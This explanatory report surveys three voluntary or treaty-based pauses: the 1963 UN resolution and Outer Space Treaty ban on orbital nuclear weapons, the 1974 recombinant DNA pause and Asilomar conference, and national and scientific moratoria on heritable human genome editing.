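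The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963. The resolution was not legally binding. *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) welcomes the two powers' stated intention not to station nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and "solemnly calls upon all States" to refrain from placing such weapons in orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way.

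American officials also agreed to attach a statement that would let the United States reopen the question of verification later, or withdraw, according to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*.

American officials argued over the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", and that argument has become important again. The United States had introduced the phrase because the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit for defence. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the aim was to leave room for nuclear anti-satellite systems. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department admitted that no one had a clear idea why they needed the loophole. Rusk said that if anyone asked whether the phrase covered all nuclear weapons and the answer was anything but yes, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all".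 The Joint Chiefs' representative gave way.

### What the United States could check by itself

According to FAS, the United States supported the resolution because it judged its own tracking systems good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit. Porteous writes that the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. Both statements are true, because radar showed that an object was in orbit and where it was going, but not what was inside.

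Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said on 8 October that tracking might still be enough as long as few objects were in orbit. If 100 to 500 appeared, there would be reason to worry. He opposed the Joint Chiefs' loophole because large numbers of legitimate, nuclear-armed defence satellites would take away "the one check on the arrangement".

American intelligence agencies had reached a compatible conclusion that summer. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63, July 15* (1963) warned that the Soviet Union could orbit one or a few nuclear-armed satellites at any time, without prior testing. But an accurate and reliable system would need a series of test flights, which the United States should be able to observe at least a year or two before the system was ready.

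Washington could not verify full Soviet compliance with the ban, but it could verify that the Soviet Union was not building an orbital force large enough to matter. It accepted the risk of a single hidden bomb because one bomb would have changed little.

### Did either side give up anything useful?

The intelligence estimate of July 1963 gives the best contemporary evidence that orbital bombs were poor weapons. A Soviet rocket used as an ordinary missile could carry a warhead at least as large as one it could put into orbit, and would be more accurate and reliable. A bomb brought down from orbit might miss by 5 to 10 nautical miles. A satellite would last about a week in a low orbit, or several months in a higher one, before the Soviet Union had to replace it.

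Keeping even five to ten armed satellites in orbit would have cost about $1 billion to set up and then $500 million to $1 billion a year, when the Soviet Union was spending $6 billion to $6.5 billion a year on all its long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines. American estimators concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not orbit a nuclear weapon in the near term, though they thought it might be tempted to do so as a political stunt. A bomb circling overhead could frighten people in a way that a missile in a silo did not. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* also gives the political problem of Soviet bombs overhead as Kennedy's reason for seeking the ban.

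Some strategists and military planners thought orbital weapons could be useful. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, argued that a few armed satellites might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack harder to plan. The Joint Chiefs expected the technology to improve. From 1961 the Soviet Union funded missiles that would travel through low orbit, so its planners evidently saw some value in attacking by that route.

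Orbital bombs had little military value, so the two countries gave up little by forgoing them, but this cannot explain why they agreed in 1963. The bombs had been just as inefficient in 1957 and 1960, when earlier proposals failed. By 1963, however, the Americans had stopped asking for inspection, and the Soviet Union had stopped linking space to foreign bases and objecting to spy satellites. Buono calls tacit Soviet acceptance of these satellites "the biggest prize of all" for Washington. A CIA official at the October meeting said that a Soviet challenge to them had been his agency's only concern.

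The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy had set up in 1961, also warned that the first orbital bomb could set off a "multiplier effect", in which one side deploys a weapon, the other builds a countermeasure, the first modifies the weapon to get around it, and so on. In September 1962 Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States had no programme to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but that it would not hesitate to follow if the Soviet Union did. In a policy paper in the State Department's published records, American restraint was likewise to last "so long as the USSR refrains".

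### From resolution to treaty

In 1965 and 1966 the United States pressed for a treaty to give the resolution more substance. Both powers submitted drafts on 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only the moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The Americans accepted the wider scope, and by September negotiators in Geneva had settled most of the provisions. By December the two powers had privately resolved their remaining disagreements, which were over who could visit installations on the moon and other celestial bodies, what states had to report about their work in space, and how far they could use soldiers and military equipment there. The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it unanimously in April.

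Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty made the 1963 appeal legally binding. Its first paragraph repeats, in almost the same words, the resolution's bans on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The second paragraph reserves the moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes only. It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, in language close to that of the Antarctic Treaty, and like that treaty it allows military personnel to do scientific work.

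The words "exclusively for peaceful purposes" apply to the moon and other celestial bodies, and Article IV does not extend them to the space between. States can therefore do much more in orbit than on the moon:

| Place | Weapons of mass destruction | Other weapons | Military activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through space, as a missile does | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| In orbit around the Earth | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, including spy and navigation satellites |
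| On the moon and other celestial bodies | Banned | Testing banned | Bases and manoeuvres banned; personnel allowed for peaceful work |

The treaty's text offers little support for reading it as a ban on all weapons in space, since Article IV would hardly need to single out weapons of mass destruction in orbit if every weapon were already illegal there. The Arms Control Association notes that some analysts nonetheless read it that way because of its repeated references to peaceful purposes. The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction, but governments commonly understand the term to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

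The treaty's inspection rules also differ between the moon and orbit. Parties may visit each other's stations on the moon on a reciprocal basis, but they have no right to examine anything in orbit. Even the right to visit moon stations is weaker than the right to inspect any station in Antarctica. A state may ask to observe another's launches, but the other need not agree.

### The missile that used part of an orbit

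The Soviet Union had meanwhile developed a weapon that came close to being an orbital one. Its fractional orbital bombardment system would send a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it completed one circuit of the Earth. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs 600 to 1,200 miles, high enough for radar to detect it early. The fractional system could fly at about 125 miles, which gave much less warning. It could also reach the United States from the south. Khrushchev boasted that an enemy would expect the missile at the front door and it would come in through the window. The radar chain in Alaska, Greenland and England had no equivalent on that side.

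Soviet engineers worked on three versions. In 1965 the Kremlin dropped two in favour of the largest, a modified intercontinental missile with a warhead of two to three megatons. The Soviet Union began flight tests about two years after supporting resolution 1884.

American officials predicted in a secret paper on a planned military space station, written after December 1965, that the Soviet Union would probably call its possession of orbital rockets "wholly compatible" with the 1963 resolution. The National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran the spy satellites, later released the paper. The resolution's wording supports that defence, because it forbids placing armed objects in orbit but not building, owning or parading the rockets.

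Article IV of the treaty has the same limit. The argument that the fractional system complied with it depends on reading "place in orbit" to mean that the weapon completes at least one circuit, so a missile that comes down earlier is merely passing through space. The tests also carried no nuclear warhead. Buono finds that the Soviet Union abandoned the programme within twenty years without ever putting a nuclear warhead in orbit.

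The weakness of this defence is that a fractional orbit can differ from a full one only in when a braking rocket fires. The same vehicle could have stayed up for another circuit, and an observer on the ground could not have known in advance whether it would. The Soviet weapon complied with the wording of the ban but had much of the effect the ban was meant to prevent.

The United States had hedged too. In August 1963, two months before the resolution, Kennedy gave top priority to Program 437, a system that used ground-launched Thor missiles with nuclear warheads to destroy satellites. It needed 36 hours of tracking data before a launch. Another nuclear system, Program 505, could reach only satellites below 200 nautical miles. Neither broke the ban, because the warheads would stay on the ground until launch. Planners also considered fitting an inspection spacecraft, Program 922, with detectors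 for nuclear material, which might have made the ban verifiable. The government cut the program's funding during the Vietnam War, and the spacecraft never flew.

### The alleged Russian weapon and the veto of 2024

In 2024 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, in violation of the Outer Space Treaty. President Vladimir Putin denied it. Stationing such a weapon in orbit would clearly breach Article IV on the reading that Rusk imposed on the Joint Chiefs in 1963. Developing one on the ground is harder to call a breach, for the same reason that the Soviet Union could build its fractional system.

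The United States and Japan tried to close this gap in the Security Council. Their draft resolution reaffirmed the duty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and also called on states not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. On 24 April 2024, thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected that the text should have covered every kind of weapon in space. That would have gone well beyond Article IV, which does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. The treaty still binds Russia, but the veto prevented the Council from extending Russia's obligations to development.

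The military case for putting nuclear weapons in orbit has changed since 1963. Bombs in orbit were a poor way to hit cities, but satellites are now a far more valuable target than the two dozen of 1962. About nine-tenths of today's satellites fly in low orbits, and most belong to companies that have chosen cheaper parts over protection against radiation. A Defense Threat Reduction Agency study, cited by Porteous, found that one low-yield explosion at high altitude could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks to months. A missile launched from the ground could do the same damage, as Program 437 was meant to, so it remains unclear how much military value keeping the weapon in orbit would add.

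Verification has become harder in one respect. Wiesner's check relied on a nearly empty sky, where a few hundred new objects would stand out. More than 48,600 objects are now tracked, and a single armed satellite could go undetected among them. Such a satellite would also matter much more than a single bomb did in 1963, so the risk that Kennedy's advisers accepted is no longer small.

In September 2025 the ban still depended entirely on each state's own intelligence. Porteous proposed adding standard rules for spacecraft that approach and inspect others, advance notice of nuclear payloads, and sensors that could confirm whether a satellite carries a warhead without revealing anything else about it. She regards the remaining obstacles as political, since companies and armed forces have already inspected satellites in orbit. Her claim that modern sensors can detect nuclear material "from significant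 distances" needs more support than she gives it. The radiation reaching a detector falls with the square of the distance, so an inspecting spacecraft would probably have to come very close. The satellite's owner, in this case Russia, would have to allow that.

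## What did the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 stop, and how did it end?

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to attach genes from a monkey virus called SV40 to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to each other, and put the result into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the gut, he argued, so an escaped culture might spread a cancer gene through the population.

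Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and by the winter of 1971 had decided not to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. At a meeting in August 1972, someone asked Mertz whether she had tried it, and she answered that she had sterilised the DNA instead. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025), the historian Doogab Yi reconstructs these events from archives and interviews.

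Meanwhile the technique became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to each other, so any two pieces cut with it would join, whatever organisms they came from. Early in 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to combine two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the combination.

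John Morrow, another of Berg's students, gave Cohen and Boyer some frog DNA, which seemed less dangerous than a tumour virus, and by October 1973 they had shown that bacteria would copy that too. Berg learned of the experiment only after they had finished it, and he was upset that his group had lost its claim to be first. Yi concludes that the halt to the tumour-virus work had inadvertently given Cohen and Boyer their opportunity.

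Boyer described the antibiotic-resistance experiment at a research conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974, and they decided to ask everyone to stop.

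### What the letter asked for

The committee's letter of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was making new plasmids that might give a bacterial strain antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that it did not already have. It also included making new plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

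The letter asked researchers only to weigh experiments with animal DNA carefully. The concern was that many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that resemble parts of tumour viruses, so a scientist who copied a random piece of animal DNA might copy one by accident. Laboratories could still put frog or fruit-fly DNA into bacteria throughout the pause. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, the committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

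The request interrupted work in progress. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, replied with a sixteen-page memorandum promising to stop his Type 1 experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, was angry because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter, which made it seem to ban research he had done for years.

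### Who came to Asilomar, and who did not

The international meeting the letter had called for opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that year and oversaw the rules that followed, describes it in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991). Berg drew up the final list of about 150 scientists, about 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

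A National Library of Medicine photograph caption names A.A. Bayov, who directed the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Molecular Biology, as head of the Soviet delegation. At the close of the meeting, one of the delegates said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that three Soviet participants hid their country's biological weapons work. If that is right, the delegate's claim was less than candid.

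Apart from the press and four lawyers, everyone at the Asilomar conference was a scientist, and the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* notes that no one represented ethics. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When asked about the risks of hybrid organisms, he proposed also discussing eugenics and control over the direction of research. He was not invited. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, which sent the conference an open letter asking that the pause continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies on the third day, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter.

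The scientists disagreed strongly. A panel on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions, but James Watson, who had signed the letter of July 1974, called for an end to the pause without such rules. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. A panel on animal viruses wanted to go ahead under the existing safety rules for cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and said researchers should first have safer carriers for the DNA. The panel moved towards his position the next day.

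On the third evening the lawyers described what might happen if someone fell ill. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules for laboratories. Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, recalled in an interview with Michigan Public (2025) the warning that less informed outsiders would step in if scientists did not take the lead. The warnings made the scientists more determined to leave with an agreement, and the organisers stayed up that night to draft one.

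Berg hoped to avoid formal votes the next morning, but Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, forced one by proposing a sentence for approval: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands. Only four or five people voted against the draft as a whole, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. A later critic cited by Grace claims, based on Cohen's and Boyer's recollections, that the atmosphere frightened people out of voting as they believed, so the margin may overstate the agreement.

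### How containment replaced the pause

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues 1975), is based on the principle that the strength of the precautions should match the estimated risk. It sets out four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and provisionally assigns experiments to them.

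| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Statement after Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic resistance in bacteria that cause human disease | Defer | Allow at moderate or high containment |
| Toxin genes put into bacteria | Defer | Still defer |
| Animal virus DNA joined to bacterial DNA | Defer | Allow at moderate containment, normally with weakened bacteria |
| DNA from mammals or birds put into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Allow at moderate containment, with weakened bacteria |
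| DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms | No separate request | Defer |
| More than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products | No separate request | Defer |

Lifting the pause therefore did not free everyone, because some deferrals stayed in place and the statement added others. A researcher who wanted to copy mammalian genes had been free to do so in 1974 after some thought, but now needed a special laboratory and bacteria that, in most cases, no one had finished developing.

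Experiments with genes from animal viruses combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment was meant to keep the bacteria in the room. At the moderate level, researchers wore gloves when they handled infectious material, transferred cultures inside ventilated safety cabinets, and kept the laboratory at lower air pressure than the corridor so that air flowed in when someone opened the door. Biological containment was meant to protect people if the physical barriers failed. Researchers used a strain of *E. coli* that grows poorly outside the laboratory, and a plasmid or virus that cannot easily carry the new gene into other bacteria. At Asilomar, some of the scientists who worked on bacterial viruses sketched a safer version of one.

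The day after the conference closed, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976, as the National Library of Medicine describes. They graded physical containment from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment had three grades. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to test that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

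A litre of dense *E. coli* culture can hold about a trillion cells, so at a survival rate of one in 100 million, roughly 10,000 bacteria would survive if someone spilled all of it. The altered strains greatly reduced the danger but did not remove the need for careful laboratory work, and Grace reports that the strains later turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

The guidelines provided for their own revision. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut bacterium, and at the end of 1978 the NIH began to relax the rules substantially. Biologists also learned that species exchange DNA in nature far more often than they had thought. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, according to Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant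 DNA* (2004).

The public dispute outlasted the pause. Opponents asked courts to forbid the experiments, and scientists argued with their neighbours at town meetings. No federal law resulted, but Grace notes that the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

### Did everyone observe the pause?

Scientists "universally observed" the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's account, Berg's article and Grace's study. These sources are not independent, because Berg led the effort, the library's account is about him and Grace drew partly on his recollections. No one inspected laboratories in 1974 or kept a register of experiments.

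Still, there are some reasons to believe the claim. The field was small, and researchers relied on a few colleagues for enzymes and plasmids, so people like Berg and Cohen had some idea of what others were planning. Scientists also gain credit by publishing, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author. But a laboratory could have done a Type 2 experiment in December 1974 and published it a year or two later, when no one would have asked about the date, and weapons scientists had no need to publish at all.

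In 1977 a rumour spread that a Californian laboratory had broken the NIH guidelines. UCSF investigated only because of the rumour, and found that a researcher in the race to clone the insulin gene had used a plasmid that was not yet certified, apparently in the mistaken belief that it had been approved. The guidelines were written rules tied to funding, while the 1974 pause had neither written rules nor funding conditions. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that no one has documented a violation of the pause by a civilian laboratory. The pause was also relatively undemanding, since it covered two types of experiment and the letter calling for it proposed an early meeting to review them.

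### The patent

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique of gene cloning in November 1974, four months into the pause. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's patents, had read in the *New York Times* that bacteria might one day make insulin, and he persuaded a hesitant Cohen to cooperate. Cohen submitted the formal description of the invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter appeared with his and Boyer's names on it.

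The patent application did not break the pause, because it relied on experiments Cohen and Boyer had already done. But it tied two signatories to the commercial future of a technology whose risks they were asking others to consider. Reimers reported in February 1975 that Stanford scientists worried how it would look to file a patent while telling everyone else to "go slow". The university's lawyer answered that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors.

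Berg knew about the patent application before the Asilomar conference. According to Yi, Berg feared publicity would derail the discussion of safety, and most participants seem not to have heard of the application. Helling asked Cohen about it at Asilomar and got no answer. The patent office accepted most of the claims on the technique on 31 March 1975, a month after the meeting, and a year later Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Stanford argued that it could use its licences to make companies follow the safety guidelines. Reimers had already conceded in a letter to the NIH that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists.

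### Was it a success?

The danger that prompted the pause turned out to be almost nonexistent, so whether the pause succeeded depends on what would have happened if the danger had been real. Grace examined the case as a precedent for reducing risks from AI and reached a mixed conclusion. Informal pressure worked remarkably well. Scientists raised the alarm without any official duty to do so, colleagues complied without enforcement, and companies later followed guidelines that did not bind them. But the scientists mostly had to give up a few months' work on experiments they could already do, and there is little sign that they prepared for hazards more than a few years away.

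How much the precautions would have helped depends on how bad an accident could be. In one of Grace's examples, a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and strict procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the harm, but if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Containment of the Asilomar kind suits harms that people can survive and learn from. Only a halt would prevent an outbreak that could destroy civilisation, and Grace doubts that the participants would have agreed to one on suspicion alone, since many of them wanted to continue their own experiments and avoid outside regulation. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained his worries away if they had concerned his own research.

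The most common criticism of the conference concerns the subjects it left out. David Baltimore, an organiser, opened it by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. The historian Susan Wright, whom the campaign group Biosafety Now quotes in *spineless again*, thinks the organisers had to do this because the conference existed to support a decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, and questions about weapons, industry and medicine would have threatened that purpose. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the meeting's legacy more in the model of scientists governing themselves than in any particular rule.

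Berg replied that these applications lay far in the future, while the health risks of planned experiments needed an answer at once. He and Baltimore thought the conference reached agreement because it kept to scientific questions. Their explanation seems right. Virologists and plasmid specialists could compare evidence about the survival of *E. coli*, but such evidence could not have settled whether parents may choose their children's genes.

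The reply justifies leaving out some subjects better than others. It is strongest on human genetic engineering, which no one could attempt in 1975. Industrial use was not remote, since Stanford had filed its patent three months earlier, as Berg knew. The organisers could point out that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibited biological weapons, and one of the conference's working groups did recommend an international ban on military applications. But the Soviet weapons programme was going ahead despite the convention. A conference of biologists could not have stopped it, although a more open discussion might have made people less likely to assume that the treaty had dealt with the problem. In 2025 the organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting put biological weapons on the agenda, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

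### Mirror bacteria

The closest recent parallel to Berg's letter is an appeal not to create mirror bacteria, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, which Katarzyna Adamala and 37 co-authors published in *Science* in December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each for its basic machinery, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. As far as anyone knows, evolution has never produced one, so scientists would have to build it.

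Immune cells, antibodies and digestive enzymes work by fitting the shape of their targets, and a reversed molecule may not fit. A mirror bacterium could therefore escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It might still find enough to eat, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. If it spread, there would be no obvious way to remove it.

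The signatories include the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and researchers who had been working towards mirror cells. Like Berg's committee, they are asking their own field to hold back, but the committee asked only for a delay. Adamala and her colleagues want no one to make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They do not consider engineered weaknesses in the bacteria, which Asilomar favoured, a sufficient safeguard, and they ask funding bodies not to support work on making mirror organisms. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, could continue.

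The 2024 appeal against building mirror bacteria has no legal force. It estimated that building one would take at least a decade, so in 2026 most laboratories still give up very little by holding back. Berg's 1974 letter reached scientists who already had the plasmids and the enzyme, and some of them had to stop experiments that were under way.

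## Is there a moratorium on editing heritable human genes, and does it hold?

No treaty forbids heritable genome editing worldwide, and governments have never agreed on a global moratorium. The United Nations tried to negotiate a ban on human cloning but produced only a nonbinding declaration. No similar negotiation on editing has begun. The existing restraints are one regional treaty, several dozen national prohibitions and repeated appeals by scientists. One researcher is known to have defied these restraints, in 2018, and as of late 2026 nobody had publicly admitted doing so since.

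The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened the regional treaty, the Oviedo Convention, for signature in 1997. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendant. The convention binds 29 European countries, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. Most EU members have ratified it. Germany has not, but it has its own statute against heritable changes to embryos, as do Canada and Australia, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024).

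### Counting the prohibitions

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) is the latest full count, and it collected policy documents from 106 countries, more than half the world's states. It is based on a reading of 126 documents and includes the excerpts behind each classification so that others can check it. Of the 106 countries, 78 had a policy on starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, eggs or sperm. Seventy prohibited it outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and three had policies too unclear to classify. No country expressly permitted it.

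Two of the survey's four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that wants the prohibitions kept. Their published tables make the count easy to check, but people often quote it loosely. Hunt (2026), for example, refers to "the law in 70 countries" in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, but the survey also counted guidelines and professional codes. The survey found no policy on such pregnancies in 28 of the countries it covered, and it left out nearly ninety others. Almost every country with a policy forbids the practice, but most countries have no known policy.

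Japan had already prohibited the reproductive use of edited embryos, but the legislation provided no penalties, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*. On 17 July 2026 parliament passed a law under which anyone who implants an edited embryo faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited Designer Babies*. The penalties take effect in July 2027.

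In the United States, any trial involving gene-edited embryos would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, but Congress bars the agency from considering one. The ban is a clause in the agency's annual funding law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it, as Congress has done every year since 2015.

Laws written before gene editing existed raise another difficulty, because it can be unclear whether they cover it. South Africa's National Health Act prohibits manipulating genetic material to achieve "the reproduction of a human being". If "reproduction" means having children, the act bans heritable editing, but if it means making a copy of a person, the act bans only cloning (Soni, *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2024). South Africa's 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing, but the ethics council that wrote them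 withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

Most of the prohibitions cover the use of edited embryos for pregnancy, but not laboratory research. In the 2020 survey, 23 countries prohibited editing embryos purely for research, four of them with exceptions, while 11 permitted it and 56 had no policy on whether to allow it. Japan's new law also allows basic research if scientists submit their plans to the government 60 days before starting.

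### The births of 2018

The American, British and Chinese academies of science organised the first international summit on human genome editing in Washington in 2015, so scientists from rival powers took part from the start. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In 2017 a committee of the US academies said that trials might be allowed, but only for serious diseases, under strict controls and after more research. Its co-chair, the bioethicist R. Alta Charo, said that the technique was not ready but "might be safe enough to try" one day, as KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) reported. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society doubted that the limit to disease would last.

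In November 2018, around the time of the second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to alter CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need in order to infect cells. A third edited child was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already protect a child from a father's infection by washing his sperm before fertilisation. There is no proof that the edits protected the girls against HIV.

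The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the work. According to Soni, no Chinese law prohibited gene editing at the time, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, reports that by 2025 He Jiankui was free and doing gene-editing research again, without government support.

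Scientists had clearly stated the norm against heritable editing three years earlier, but He Jiankui went ahead anyway. Only China's courts punished him, and only after the children were born, on a charge that would not have applied to a licensed doctor. The sentence probably warned others, but no court could remove the edits from the children, and no international body would have had the power to act if China had done nothing.

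### Why the academies avoided the word

*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the Hong Kong organisers' statement, in which they judged the risks "too great to permit clinical trials of germline editing at this time". The germline is the cells that pass DNA to descendants. The organisers also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps from the laboratory to trials, which people alarmed by the births could take as planning for more of them.

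In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped develop CRISPR; Paul Berg, who had led the recombinant DNA pause; and the geneticist Eric Lander, who had praised the US academies' report two years earlier. The group asked each government to declare that it would allow no heritable editing in patients for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its own society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue.

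The plan needed no negotiation, and each government kept its right to decide. But any government could revoke its promise, a weakness the plan shared with the military pauses that Cleobury describes.

The presidents of the US National Academy of Sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society replied at once in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). They shared the signatories' concerns and noted that both summits had already called clinical use irresponsible, but they neither called for a moratorium nor argued against one. They offered an international commission to define the criteria for deciding whether a proposed trial should go ahead, and their reasons have to be inferred from that offer. They also wanted broad agreement in society before any decision.

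In 2019 neither approach allowed a trial, but they differed over what would happen later. Under the moratorium, editing would remain prohibited until a government publicly decided to allow it. Under agreed criteria, a scientist who met them would have a strong case for permission, and anyone who wanted to refuse would have to justify it.

The commission's 2020 report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, describes the oversight a country would need before allowing any clinical use. The Center for Genetics and Society complained that the report mentioned the Oviedo Convention only in a footnote and dismissed the existing bans with the phrase "many countries". The Center thought experts were treating the subject as if it were undecided, although dozens of governments had already made decisions about it.

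The World Health Organization's 2021 governance framework recommended an international registry of trials, a confidential way to report malpractice, and fair access to any treatments, but it did not bind any government. It also called for a review after three years, which had not appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

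The third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*. The organisers' reasons were that nobody had shown the technique to be safe and effective, and that the rules and ethical principles for using it responsibly did not exist. As in 2018, the phrase "at this time" left open the possibility of accepting it later.

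### Ten years, and the companies that object

The longest proposed fixed-term pause is the ten-year moratorium that the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for in May 2025. They repeated the call in November 2025 because companies were trying to make heritable editing commercially respectable. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they urged regulators, funders and journal editors to deny recognition to anyone who pursued it outside the established rules.

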